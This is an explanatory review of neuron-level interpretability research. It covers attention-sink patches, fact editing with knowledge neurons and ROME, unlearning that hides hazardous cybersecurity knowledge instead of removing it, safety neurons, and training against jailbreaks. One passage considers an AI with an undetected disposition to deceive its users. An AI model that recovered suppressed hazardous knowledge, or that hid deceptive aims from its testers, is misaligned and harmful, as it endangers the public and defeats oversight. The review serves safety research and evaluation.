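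Setting the suspected neurons to zero removed the large norms from both the first token and the repeated ones, which confirms that the large norms share a cause. Yona and colleagues found one or two such neurons in an early layer of each of the four models they summarise. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, found neuron 7890 by a different method, searching for neurons with unusually large weights. When they stopped a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it, that token became a sink, as the diagnosis predicts.

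*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains why these activations get so large. In the neurons responsible, the gate and up vectors are nearly parallel, so gate · x and up · x grow together and the activation grows with their square. If both are 3, the activation is about 9, and if both are 30, it is about 900. The affected coordinates of the residual stream then hold values typically 100 to 1,000 times larger than what the middle layers add to them.

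### The patch and its side effects

Deleting neuron 7890 would also remove the normal sink on the first token, which earlier research had linked to fluent text, so the patch leaves that token alone. In the published code, the patch records the neuron's up · x at the second token, where the value should be ordinary, and uses it for every later token. For example, if a repeated word has a gate · x of 10 and an up · x of 20, replacing the 20 with an ordinary value of 0.1 reduces the neuron's activation from about 200 to about 1.

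Yona and colleagues show examples in which the patched model keeps repeating the word, but they don't report how often the patch succeeds. They measured its side effects on five standard benchmarks. The table gives the change in each score in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Llama 1 | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
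| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

They call these changes negligible, which seems fair for Llama 2. But in Mistral, all five scores fell. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all five would fall about 3% of the time, so the patch may have made Mistral slightly worse. The benchmarks also contain little of the text that the patch affects most, so tests on computer logs, tables and song lyrics would be more informative.

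The patch doesn't fix the underlying weakness, since the first attention layer still can't distinguish a long run of a word from a single one. A more thorough solution is to change the model's design before training. Li and colleagues normalised the output of each attention head, which suppressed sinks and made training faster. Sun and colleagues found that they could suppress either the sinks or the huge activations without making the model worse at predicting text. Models can therefore learn to do without sinks, although removing them from a model that has learned to use them harms it.

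### Why these repairs worked

In the vision transformers and Llama 2, the neurons responsible were few and far more active than the rest, so researchers could find them by ranking neurons by activation size, without knowing what any neuron meant. Jiang and colleagues point out that nobody could have discovered register neurons by matching their activations to the contents of images, because the neurons' role is unrelated to any particular content. An automatic method might well have described them as "plain background" neurons. These cases are therefore good evidence for editing neurons, but they provide little evidence about whether written descriptions of neurons are useful.

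The neurons also did much the same thing whatever the image or text was about, so one edit worked on thousands of images, and a constant could do what the register neurons did. The faults were easy to measure, because a patch either exceeds the norm threshold or doesn't, and there are plenty of new images to test.

But a fault can seem to meet these conditions and still come back. *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator that reproduces some of its training images almost exactly when given certain prompts. It reported that a few neurons, often only one, were responsible for each memorised image, and that switching them off prevented the copying. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) found that, with the original prompts, switching off the neurons cut the share of memorised images that the model reproduced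 from 98% to 20%. With the neurons still off, slightly altered inputs brought the share back up to 99%.

The neurons were few and the copying was easy to measure, but the repair had blocked only one route to each image. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that different inputs could produce the same image through quite different activations. In Llama 2, by contrast, Yona and colleagues found that other inputs that caused the same fault did so through the same neurons. A local repair is reliable only if every important route to the fault passes through the neurons the engineer changes, and the engineer can't establish that by testing only the inputs that first revealed the fault.

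### Faults in reasoning and aims

Most errors in reasoning aren't caused by a few very strong neurons. Nobody has shown that every error like the one about 9.11 and 9.8 involves the neurons that Transluce suppressed, and the circuit for the Dallas question included hundreds of neurons.

Some apparent failures of reasoning could have a mechanical cause. For example, a model that misreads a long log file full of identical lines may do so because of unwanted attention sinks. Looking for tokens with extreme norms takes little work, so it makes sense to do that before a full trace.

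Bad aims are much harder to repair this way. There is no equivalent of the norm threshold for detecting a model's disposition to deceive its users. The disposition might appear only in situations that the test data doesn't include, and it could take a different form in a conversation about money than in one about code. In all three successful cases, people had also noticed the fault before anyone looked for the neurons, but the most worrying aims are the ones that nobody has noticed.

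None of this rules out a bad aim that depends on a few neurons. But if an engineer found a neuron whose removal stopped a model from lying in 1,000 test conversations, that would be much like the first result on memorised images. The engineer would still have to search for other inputs that made the edited model lie.

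## Editing facts and checking whether knowledge was removed

Switching off a few neurons stopped an image generator from copying its training images, but the copies came back when researchers altered the inputs. Researchers have had similar problems with facts in language models. A company might want to correct a fact that has changed since training, or to delete dangerous information. Both would be easy if each fact were stored in its own small part of the network, and two well-known papers appeared to find such parts.

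### Four neurons per fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, which has 36,864 neurons and can fill in a blank such as "The capital of Ireland is __". They looked for the neurons behind each fact as follows:

1. They took several differently worded prompts for the same fact, about nine on average.
2. For each prompt, they used Integrated Gradients to score each neuron's effect on the probability of the right answer, averaging over 20 steps from zero to its real activation:

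 attribution = activation × average gradient

3. They kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as much as the top one.
4. Of these, they kept the neurons that turned up for most of the prompts, in order to drop any that responded only to a particular wording.

The procedure found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. This is weak evidence of how many neurons a fact involves, because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cut-off in step 4 until the average fell between two and five.

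The better evidence came from text that wasn't used to find the neurons. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on web pages that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on pages that mentioned only the first half. The two neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and much less to one calling it an iconic destination. So the neurons seem to respond to the relation between the two names as well as the names themselves.

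Changing the neurons had a real but modest effect. Setting them to zero cut the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues made the same changes to neurons picked only for being active, the probability moved by less than 2%. But a 29% cut lowers a probability of 60% to about 43%, so the right answer may well remain the most likely one. Dai and colleagues called the experiments a proof of concept and left precise control for later work.

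### Rewriting one layer

A year later, Kevin Meng and colleagues proposed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes weights instead of activations. It relies on causal tracing. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", the researcher runs the model normally and records its internal vectors, then runs it again with noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that it no longer answers "Seattle". In further noisy runs, the researcher restores one recorded vector at a time and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

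Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of middle-layer MLP blocks at the last token of the subject had a large effect on the model's answer. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the resulting theory as a two-step process in which a middle MLP block retrieves the fact and attention near the top of the model copies it into the answer.

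ROME edits one of those middle blocks. It treats the neurons' activations on "Space Needle" as a key, computes an output that would make the model answer "Rome", and changes the block's output weights so that the key produces that output. In its simplest form, the change is:

 new weights = old weights + (wanted output − old output) × key / (key · key)

Suppose the block has two neurons and outputs a single number, positive for Seattle and negative for Rome. The output weights are 2 and 1. Both neurons have an activation of 1 on "Space Needle", so the output is 3. To change the output to −3, the formula subtracts 3 from each weight, leaving −1 and −2.

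| Text | Activations | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Space Needle" | 1, 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Another Seattle landmark | 1, 0 | 2 | −1 |
| A question that starts from Seattle | 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |

The edit succeeds, but it also makes the model place another landmark in Rome, because that landmark shares a neuron with the Space Needle. The edit has no effect on a question that starts from Seattle, such as which tower the city is famous for, because that question's activations are at right angles to the key. The full method adjusts the direction of the change to disturb other keys less, which helps with the second row of the table but not the third.

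### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Causal tracing appeared to justify editing the middle layers, since it located facts there. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning by comparing the tracing results for each fact with the effects of editing it using ROME. Niu and colleagues note that the two didn't match. Knowing where tracing had located a fact helped little in choosing which layer to edit, and edits could work well in layers where tracing had found almost nothing.

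Editing a layer that contributed nothing to a fact can still change the model's answer, because every layer adds to the same residual stream. Suppose that "Seattle" leads "Rome" by 5 points, with 4 of them coming from layer 6, 1 from layer 12 and none from layer 20. If an engineer makes layer 20 add 8 points for "Rome" whenever the Space Needle comes up, "Rome" will lead by 3 and the answer will change. The 5 points for "Seattle" are still in the stream, but the edit outweighs them.

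Causal tracing finds the parts of a model that its current answer depends on, but an edit can work anywhere that a large enough change produces a different answer. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored there. This may not matter for updating the answer to a common question, but it matters a great deal for removing information, because the model can still use the old fact to answer any question that doesn't trigger the edit.

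### Grammar neurons and one-way capitals

Niu and colleagues questioned whether these methods find knowledge at all. They applied Dai and colleagues' procedure to grammar, using pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses". In BERT, "this" and "that" shared one high-scoring neuron, and "these" and "those" shared another. Suppressing these neurons shifted the model's probabilities much as suppressing knowledge neurons did. Niu and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns", or which words tend to occur together, and that the knowledge-neuron theory is "at best, an oversimplification".

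The grammar result is weaker evidence against the theory than they suggest. A language model can reasonably have a neuron that tracks plurals, and this doesn't rule out other neurons that track capitals. The result does show that the procedure will return a handful of neurons for almost any regularity. Its cut-off is meant to leave two to five neurons, so finding so few isn't evidence that the model stores the information compactly.

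Their tests of edited facts are harder to dispute. Researchers usually check whether an edit works, whether it survives rewording, and whether it leaves unrelated facts alone. The rewording test is easy if it only changes "The capital of Canada is" to "Canada's capital is". Yunzhi Yao and colleagues had added a stricter test in 2023. If an edit changes the university that Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also change the city where he studied from Dublin to Boston. Edited models passed the rewording tests about 90% of the time and the stricter test about 50% of the time.

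Niu and colleagues added two more tests. A model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada", and a change to what treats a toothache should carry over to "tooth pain". ROME did badly on both. The first test may be a little unfair, because unedited language models also have trouble with facts in reverse, a weakness known as the reversal curse. That objection doesn't apply to the synonym test, since an edit that really replaced a fact should still hold when the prompt uses a near-identical phrase.

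### When García Márquez became Borges

In their November 2026 work for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons until a model gave a wrong answer about a fact. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, this took between 44 and 273 neurons, 凤凰网 reports. The probability of the right answer fell gradually as they switched off more.

This is compatible with the average of four in BERT, because Dai and colleagues measured a fall in probability while Shone and Dunlap required a wrong answer, and the models differ greatly in size. But Shone and Dunlap's result is much closer to what an engineer would need to know to delete a fact.

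Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, and that the model recalled facts through several interpretable paths. In one case, they suppressed the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, and the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of Gabriel García Márquez.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose that four groups of neurons each add to the scores of three possible authors.

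| Group | García Márquez | Borges | Cervantes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers in Spanish | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Latin American literature | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Colombia | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The novel's title | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **5** | **2** |

Removing the title group leaves García Márquez ahead by 6 to 5, so a test of that group alone would suggest that it doesn't matter. Removing the Colombia group as well puts Borges ahead by 5 to 4, a wrong answer that fits all the information the model has left. Shone and Dunlap suggest that some hallucinations, the confident false statements that language models often make, may arise this way, when a model lacks one piece of information and gives an answer that fits the rest. The Borges case illustrates this idea, but a gap that researchers create on purpose can't show how often natural gaps lead to hallucinations.

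They describe such facts as distributed but still readable, which helps more with understanding an answer than with editing one, because none of the groups in the example belongs to this fact alone. Suppressing the Colombia group would also affect questions about Bogotá or coffee, though the engineer can see from its label that those need checking. Dai and colleagues had earlier found a hint of this sharing in BERT, where two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, had 1.23 knowledge neurons in common on average, while facts about different relations had almost none.

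How much "readable" means depends on how strictly one judges whether a neuron is related to a fact. With up to 273 neurons to explain, a generous judge could find some connection for many of them. A useful test would be to give a judge the lists of neuron labels for several facts and ask the judge to match each list to its fact. If the lists for two Latin American novels were interchangeable, the labels would describe the subject area rather than the fact.

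The example also shows that a model can answer wrongly and still hold the fact. After both groups are removed, García Márquez still has 4 points and Cervantes 2, so the model would answer correctly if a multiple-choice question offered those two but not Borges. The dispute about unlearning centres on this difference between losing a fact and ranking it second.

### Unlearning and its exam

Unlearning means further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. In AI safety, it is mainly used on hazardous knowledge that a model picked up from its original training text, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes as 3,668 questions with four answers each. The test comes with collections of text on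 biology and cybersecurity, some for the model to forget and some for it to retain.

The team that introduced the WMDP benchmark in 2024 also proposed an unlearning method called RMU. It trains a model to change its internal activations on hazardous text while keeping them nearly the same on other text. RMU lowered WMDP scores without much harm to general ability, and the team suggested in the paper's abstract that unlearning may be "a concrete path" to reducing malicious use.

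But a model can score low without losing any knowledge. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 publicly available models that others had put through unlearning, using the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. In the standard test, the model chooses A, B, C or D. According to 凤凰网, some of the models scored close to 25%, about what guessing would produce. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model could answer before unlearning.

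A harmless example is a multiple-choice question about which port number ordinary web traffic uses. A model might assign each of the four answer letters a probability of 25%, but still assign "80" twice the probability of any other number listed. A tester who looked only at the letters would probably conclude that the model had lost the answer, when it had lost only the link between the answer and its letter.

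A model that had lost the material would still rank the right answer first on about a quarter of the questions by chance, or somewhat more if the wrong options were easy to rule out. Ranking it first on most questions is well above that. This doesn't mean that the model would write out the right text when a user asked, but it does mean that, for these 14 models, we can't infer from a low score that the knowledge is missing.

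The other nine may not have lost it either. Some unlearning methods disturb the model whenever the topic comes up, and a strong enough disturbance would spoil the comparison of answers too.

### Two kinds of hiding

Shone and Dunlap compared neurons before and after unlearning and found two broad patterns. Both are side effects of training the model to score badly on a topic, so neither involves deliberate concealment of knowledge.

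In the first group, text about cybersecurity disrupts the model's later computation, while on other topics the model works much as before. They liken this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The methods that looked most successful on the standard test belonged to this group, which makes sense, because a disrupted model will do badly on a test whether or not it knows the subject.

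In the second pattern, the model seems to work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output. Several methods that train the model directly against the unwanted answers have this effect, largely by strengthening neurons that are active on nearly all text, not just text about the subject to be removed. An engineer who looked only at the final output would see similarly low scores in both patterns.

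Shone and Dunlap also intervened in some of these models and found that this could move answers that unlearning had pushed down back to first place. This is the strongest part of the evidence, because such an intervention can release information already in the model but can't supply thousands of facts about cybersecurity. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

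Others had already suspected, without examining neurons, that unlearning can hide knowledge rather than remove it. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found that when supposedly unlearned models were given some of the facts back, they could regain 88% of their earlier accuracy on other facts that couldn't be worked out from those. Studying neurons helps explain how the knowledge is hidden, which gives some idea of which unlearning methods to distrust.

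Hiding knowledge can still be worthwhile if people can reach a model only through a company's website. A block that stops most requests reduces the risk, and the company can watch for attempts to get round it. But the 23 models were public, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can alter them without supervision. The purpose of unlearning in open models is to remove the knowledge, rather than only block answers that use it.

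### Why neurons misled editors and helped auditors

Researchers became too confident about editing facts because of what they found in neurons. They identified a few neurons that affected a fact, changed the model's answer by altering those neurons or a nearby layer, and took the change as a sign that they had found where the fact was stored. In unlearning, exam scores made researchers falsely confident that knowledge had been removed, and looking inside the model helped correct that.

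The count of 14 out of 23 came from comparing the probabilities of answers, which requires no knowledge of neurons. The neurons provided the explanation and a way to check it.

The tasks also differ in that neurons can help an auditor find remaining knowledge even when they are a poor guide to editing it. Finding a single route to the knowledge is enough to show that it remains, even if the inspection covers only a small part of the model. As with the memorised images, showing that the knowledge is gone means ruling out every route to it, which a list of neurons can't do. An inspection that finds nothing therefore proves much less than one that finds the knowledge.

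### Two forgotten authors

A separate study, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, reached a similar conclusion without looking at neurons. The researchers used a benchmark of 200 fictional authors with 20 questions about each. They trained a small Llama model on all the authors, then applied unlearning methods to make it forget some of them. Because the authors don't exist, the model could only have learned about them from this training. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) brought the study to a wider audience a week after the Fellows' posts.

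The benchmark's main score, Forget Quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the forgotten authors. A high score means that the test didn't detect a difference between the two models' behaviour, so a score of 0.999 doesn't mean that the model has forgotten 99.9% of the material. For the smallest set, with two forgotten authors, the test used only 40 questions, so it could easily miss a difference.

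Gupta and colleagues then had a second language model reword each of the 40 questions in eight styles, revising its attempts when they failed. A third model judged how much of the true answer each reply revealed.

| Method | Forget Quality | Replies that leaked | Leaks when the prompt was multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% |
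| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – |

Three of the methods scored above 0.9, yet unlearning reduced the leaks by less than 15 percentage points at best. Multiple-choice prompts produced the fewest leaks under every method. Shone and Dunlap also found, on WMDP, that a multiple-choice exam made unlearning look more thorough than it was.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. The judge counted a reply as a leak if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a low threshold. When a person checked ten replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, the two agreed on seven. In two of the three disagreements, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong reply as a leak. A judge that accepts plausible guesses would find "leaks" even in a model that had never been trained on information about the authors, so the right baseline to subtract is that model's leak rate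 rather than 0%.

Plain translations of the questions into seven languages produced a far lower leak rate of 2.95%. But for these translations, Gupta and colleagues measured the overlap in wording between the reply and the reference answer, which is a crude measure across languages. The rate was 10% in German for all four methods and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. This pattern may be due to the measure as much as to the models.

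They also tested two methods that leave the weights alone and try to suppress the information through the prompt. Whether a method appears to work can depend heavily on who chose the test. Both methods did fairly well on the measures their inventors had used. For one of them, forgetting accuracy stayed near 60% as the number of authors to forget grew from two to 20, while its Forget Quality fell from 0.266 to about 0.001.

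The fictional authors make for a clean experiment, but the model learned about them in a short burst of extra training, whereas it picked up its hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity from a great deal of text over its whole training. The cybersecurity knowledge probably has more routes to the output, which would make it harder to remove. Its removal is also harder to check, because a proper comparison needs a second model that never saw the hazardous text, and unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of training such a model from scratch.

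## Toxic neurons, safety neurons and what safety training changes

Many unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and training a model not to be abusive can work in much the same way. Neurons that promote swear words account for only a small part of what this training achieved. Researchers based a 2024 explanation of the training on these neurons, and they were right about the neurons themselves.

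### Neurons that promote insults

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, which has 98,304 neurons. They trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments to find the direction in the residual stream that best separates toxic comments from others. They then picked the 128 neurons whose output vectors pointed most nearly in that direction. One of these neurons promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", and another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

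The team then made the model less toxic with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on people's preferences. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred continuation and a rejected one. Let P be the trained model's probability for the preferred continuation divided by the original model's, and let N be the same ratio for the rejected one. DPO minimises:

 loss = −log σ(β log P − β log N)

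Here σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, often 0.1. At the start, P and N are both 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred continuation becomes twice as likely and the rejected continuation becomes half as likely, the loss falls to 0.63.

In this experiment, the rejected continuations were toxic. On 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit abusive text, training reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, and the toxic neurons' output vectors stayed almost the same. But those neurons activated less, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the directions that activate them.

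Oddly, the output vectors in those earlier layers had mostly moved in the opposite direction to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the activations of GPT-2's neurons, most of which are slightly negative when the neurons are not firing. A negative activation reverses the direction of whatever the neuron writes. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and training moves its output vector by 0.01 in one direction, its contribution moves by 0.001 in the opposite direction.

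So the model could still produce abuse, but it had learned to route around the neurons that promote it.

### How much those neurons explain

The toxic neurons activate less after DPO, but that doesn't show that their lower activations are why the model stopped swearing. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether they were in GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each model before DPO, they set each neuron in a chosen group to its average activation after DPO. If the group explains the effect of training, this change alone should reduce toxicity about as much as DPO does.

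The researchers patched the 256 neurons whose output vectors were closest to the toxic direction, and then every neuron whose contribution to that direction had fallen during DPO. The last two columns show how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity each patch reproduced.

| Model | Toxicity before and after DPO | 256 toxic neurons | All neurons that became less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545, 0.210 | 24% | 121% |
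| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496, 0.241 | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488, 0.245 | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507, 0.191 | 16% | 117% |

The toxic neurons accounted for the largest share of the effect in GPT-2 medium, the model in which Lee and colleagues had developed the explanation, but that share was still less than a quarter. Under a stricter definition, which requires a toxic word among the ten tokens a neuron promotes most, only seven neurons in Llama and three in Gemma counted as toxic, and they explained 2% and 0.4% of the effect, respectively.

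The neurons in the last column make up 52–58% of each model. Yang and colleagues sort them into four groups, according to whether a neuron's output vector points towards toxicity or away from it and whether its activation is positive or negative. DPO lowers the activations of neurons that point towards toxicity and raises those of neurons that point away. In Llama the four groups are almost equal in size. Someone who searched only for neurons that promote swear words would miss the ones that suppress them.

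Two signs always give four combinations, so the existence of four groups is unsurprising. The more important findings are that all four groups matter and that nearly half of the model's neurons moved towards toxicity. The patch leaves those neurons out, which is probably why it beat DPO itself in two models. The patch's success doesn't show that half the neurons are necessary, since a well-chosen 5% might have done nearly as well.

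Another weakness is the use of a single toxic direction. Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2 medium, for different kinds of toxic language, and found that about 75% of neurons pointed towards toxicity according to one direction and away from it according to another. Whether a neuron is labelled toxic therefore depends partly on which direction is used.

### A few large shifts and many small ones

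The toxic neurons are still unusual. In Llama, these 256 neurons are about 0.06% of the total but account for 3% of the effect, so on average each contributes over 50 times as much as the average neuron. Neurons can stand out this much and still account for little of the effect, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose a model is completing "You are such a piece of", and a swear word scores 4 points higher than "work". After DPO, "work" scores 6 points higher than the swear word, so training has shifted the difference by 10 points.

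| Neurons | Number | Change in the lead from each | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic neurons | 10 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Others that moved away from swearing | 54,500 | −0.001 | −54.5 |
| Others that moved towards swearing | 45,500 | +0.001 | +45.5 |
| **All** | **100,010** | | **−10** |

A researcher who ranked neurons by how much they changed would find the ten toxic ones at the top, each with 100 times the effect of any other. Their labels would make sense, and patching any one of them would visibly lower the chance of a swear word. But patching all ten lowers the lead only from 4 to 3, so the model still swears. The other 100,000 neurons account for 90% of the change, although each one's effect is too small to notice.

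A random control would make this harder to see. A typical sample of 1,000 of the small neurons contains 545 that moved away from swearing and 455 that moved towards it. Their effects nearly cancel, and together they lower the lead by only 0.09, less than one toxic neuron does, so the researcher could easily conclude that the effect is specific to the toxic neurons.

Real shifts vary much more in size than those in this example, but the example is closer to what Yang and colleagues measured than the original account was. They also found that shifting the activations of 55% of neurons by only 1% each, without any training, lowered toxicity at least as much as DPO did in all four models.

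### Neurons that restore refusals

Toxic language is only one part of safety, which in this research mostly means not giving harmful replies. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons behind safe replies in general. They didn't start from what a neuron writes:

1. They trained versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma to follow instructions, then used DPO to make a safer copy of each.
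2. They ran both versions on the same text and ranked neurons by how much their activations differed.
3. They had the less safe version write replies. Before each token, they ran the safer copy on the text so far and transferred the activations of the top-ranked neurons.

With about 20,000 neurons, or 3–6% of the total, they report recovering over 90% of the safer model's performance. This compares the final scores, which is generous, because the less safe model didn't start from zero. On the main test, where lower is safer, Gemma went from −8.2 to −12.6, while its safer copy scored −13.6. The patched score is 93% of the safer copy's, but the patch achieved only 81% of the improvement. Here is the share of the improvement on all four tests:

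| Test | Llama 2 | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 102% | 97% | 81% |
| RedTeam | 104% | 87% | 67% |
| HarmBench | 81% | 82% | 71% |
| JailBreakLLMs | 80% | 74% | 77% |

A small share of neurons still had a large effect, which carried over to tests the team hadn't used to find them. General ability declined only slightly. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 0.1 or less in these models. The same number of random neurons, matched layer by layer, had no effect. When the team repeated the training with five random seeds, the sets of neurons it found overlapped by more than 95%.

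The random control is weaker than it looks, because random neurons change less during training, so copying them transfers less of the change. A fairer control would use neurons that changed just as much for an unrelated reason. The training method also favoured a neuron-level result, because it could only rescale activations in the MLP blocks, so any gain in safety had to come through neurons. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that developers often train all of a model's weights, and say they don't know how this would affect their findings.

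All of this is compatible with Yang and colleagues' findings. A set of 20,000 neurons is nearly 80 times as large as a set of 256, and Chen and colleagues chose neurons by how much they changed, regardless of what the neurons write. If the small shifts in the example above varied in size, a few per cent of the neurons could account for most of the effect even if none of them were toxic neurons.

The safety neurons are hard to interpret, however. Chen and colleagues read the output vectors of the top ones in Llama 2 and found nothing related to safety. One promotes words related to food, another conjunctions and a third closing brackets. The name "safety neuron" therefore describes the effect of copying the neuron's activation rather than what the neuron represents. Chen and colleagues say they don't know how these neurons make a model safer.

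The safety neurons also affect helpfulness. About 15,000 of them were also among the neurons that changed most when the team used DPO to make the model more helpful. When the team gave the safer Llama 2 the helpful version's activations on these shared neurons, it became more helpful and less safe. The reverse swap made the helpful version safer and less helpful. Chen and colleagues suggest that this overlap is why safety training often makes models less helpful. An engineer who turns these neurons up or down to change safety will probably change helpfulness too.

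### Training only the chosen neurons

Copying activations requires a model that is already safe. More recent methods use the neurons to decide which weights to train. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a probe in each layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones and selects the neurons that contribute most to recognising the harmful ones. It groups these neurons into clusters with similar activity, then trains one change to the input weights that all neurons in a cluster share, while freezing the rest of the model.

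The experiment measured how often each of ten text models gave an unsafe reply to 1,000 jailbreak prompts. LoRA, one of the methods compared, trains small added matrices without selecting neurons, whereas SN-Tune, an earlier method, does select them.

| Method | Weights trained, in millions | Unsafe replies | Unsafe replies, according to a second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 44.5% | 17.0% |
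| Full fine-tuning | 7,616.5 | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| LoRA | 4.1 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| SN-Tune | 115.8 | 50.4% | 11.2% |
| NeST | 0.4 | 1.1% | 3.9% |

NeST nearly matched full fine-tuning while updating a tiny fraction of the weights, and it was trained only on plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks. But its lead over LoRA almost disappeared when a second model judged the replies and classified far fewer of them as unsafe. SN-Tune's poor result on the main test shows that selecting "safety neurons" isn't enough by itself.

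Behrouzi and colleagues describe the loss of capability from NeST as minor. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 60.3% on school mathematics problems, from 60.9% to 57.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 74.0% to 69.1% on science questions. The drop on science questions is noticeable for a method meant to leave the rest of the model alone. They report these scores only for NeST, so it's unclear whether full fine-tuning would have lowered accuracy more.

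The trained models refused 0.9% of 500 harmless prompts. The prompts came from the same collection of reasoning questions as the harmless training examples, so this was an easy test. A harder test would use harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a frozen process on a computer.

None of the methods in the table was compared with training an equal number of random neurons, so the results can't show whether the benefit comes from choosing the right neurons or from training few weights. *SafeNexus* (2026) included that control and gives better evidence that the choice matters. In two multimodal models, training selected neurons, which contain 0.05% of the weights, reduced successful attacks by 17.2% to 26.1%. Training random neurons with the same number of weights did much worse, as did LoRA and full fine-tuning.

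Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, select individual weights instead of neurons. They estimate how much a typical change in each weight would affect a safety score:

 importance = |typical variation of the weight × gradient of the safety score|

A weight matters most if it tends to vary a lot and the score is sensitive to it. Training the top 1% for 100 steps cut successful attacks on unsafe models by more than half. When safe models were trained on ordinary tasks for 1,000 steps, freezing the top weights kept the loss of safety within 1%. In standard models, many of the most important weights were in the attention blocks, which a list of MLP neurons leaves out.

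### Do different searches find the same neurons?

If a model has a definite set of safety neurons, searches that use different harmful requests should find roughly the same ones. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this for several methods, including the search behind SN-Tune, in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* In that search, "neurons" are rows and columns of weight matrices, some of them in attention blocks. The team ran it on ten sets of harmful requests for each of four models, then divided the number of neurons found every time by the number found at least once. This ratio was between 0.48 and 0.62, but fell to between 0.14 and 0.19 when they removed neurons that also mattered for ordinary requests.

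Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region. But their overlap score can be low even when the searches mostly agree. If ten searches each found 1,000 neurons, with 900 shared by all ten and 100 that no other search found, they would find 1,900 neurons in total and the score would be 900 / 1,900 = 0.47. With 650 shared neurons and 350 unique ones, the score would be 0.16. So up to about two-thirds of each list could be stable even where the scores are lower.

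NeST's lists look far more consistent, with a 90% overlap between the lists from two sources of harmful requests. But that figure covers only two lists at a time. In the example with 900 shared neurons, any two lists would score 900 / 1,100 = 82%. When Behrouzi and colleagues changed only the probe's random seed, the overlap was 77%.

The drop in scores after removing general-purpose neurons is more informative than the scores themselves, because it suggests that much of the stable part consists of neurons the model also needs for ordinary text. This fits the food words and closing brackets that Chen and colleagues found, and the large overlap between safety and helpfulness neurons.

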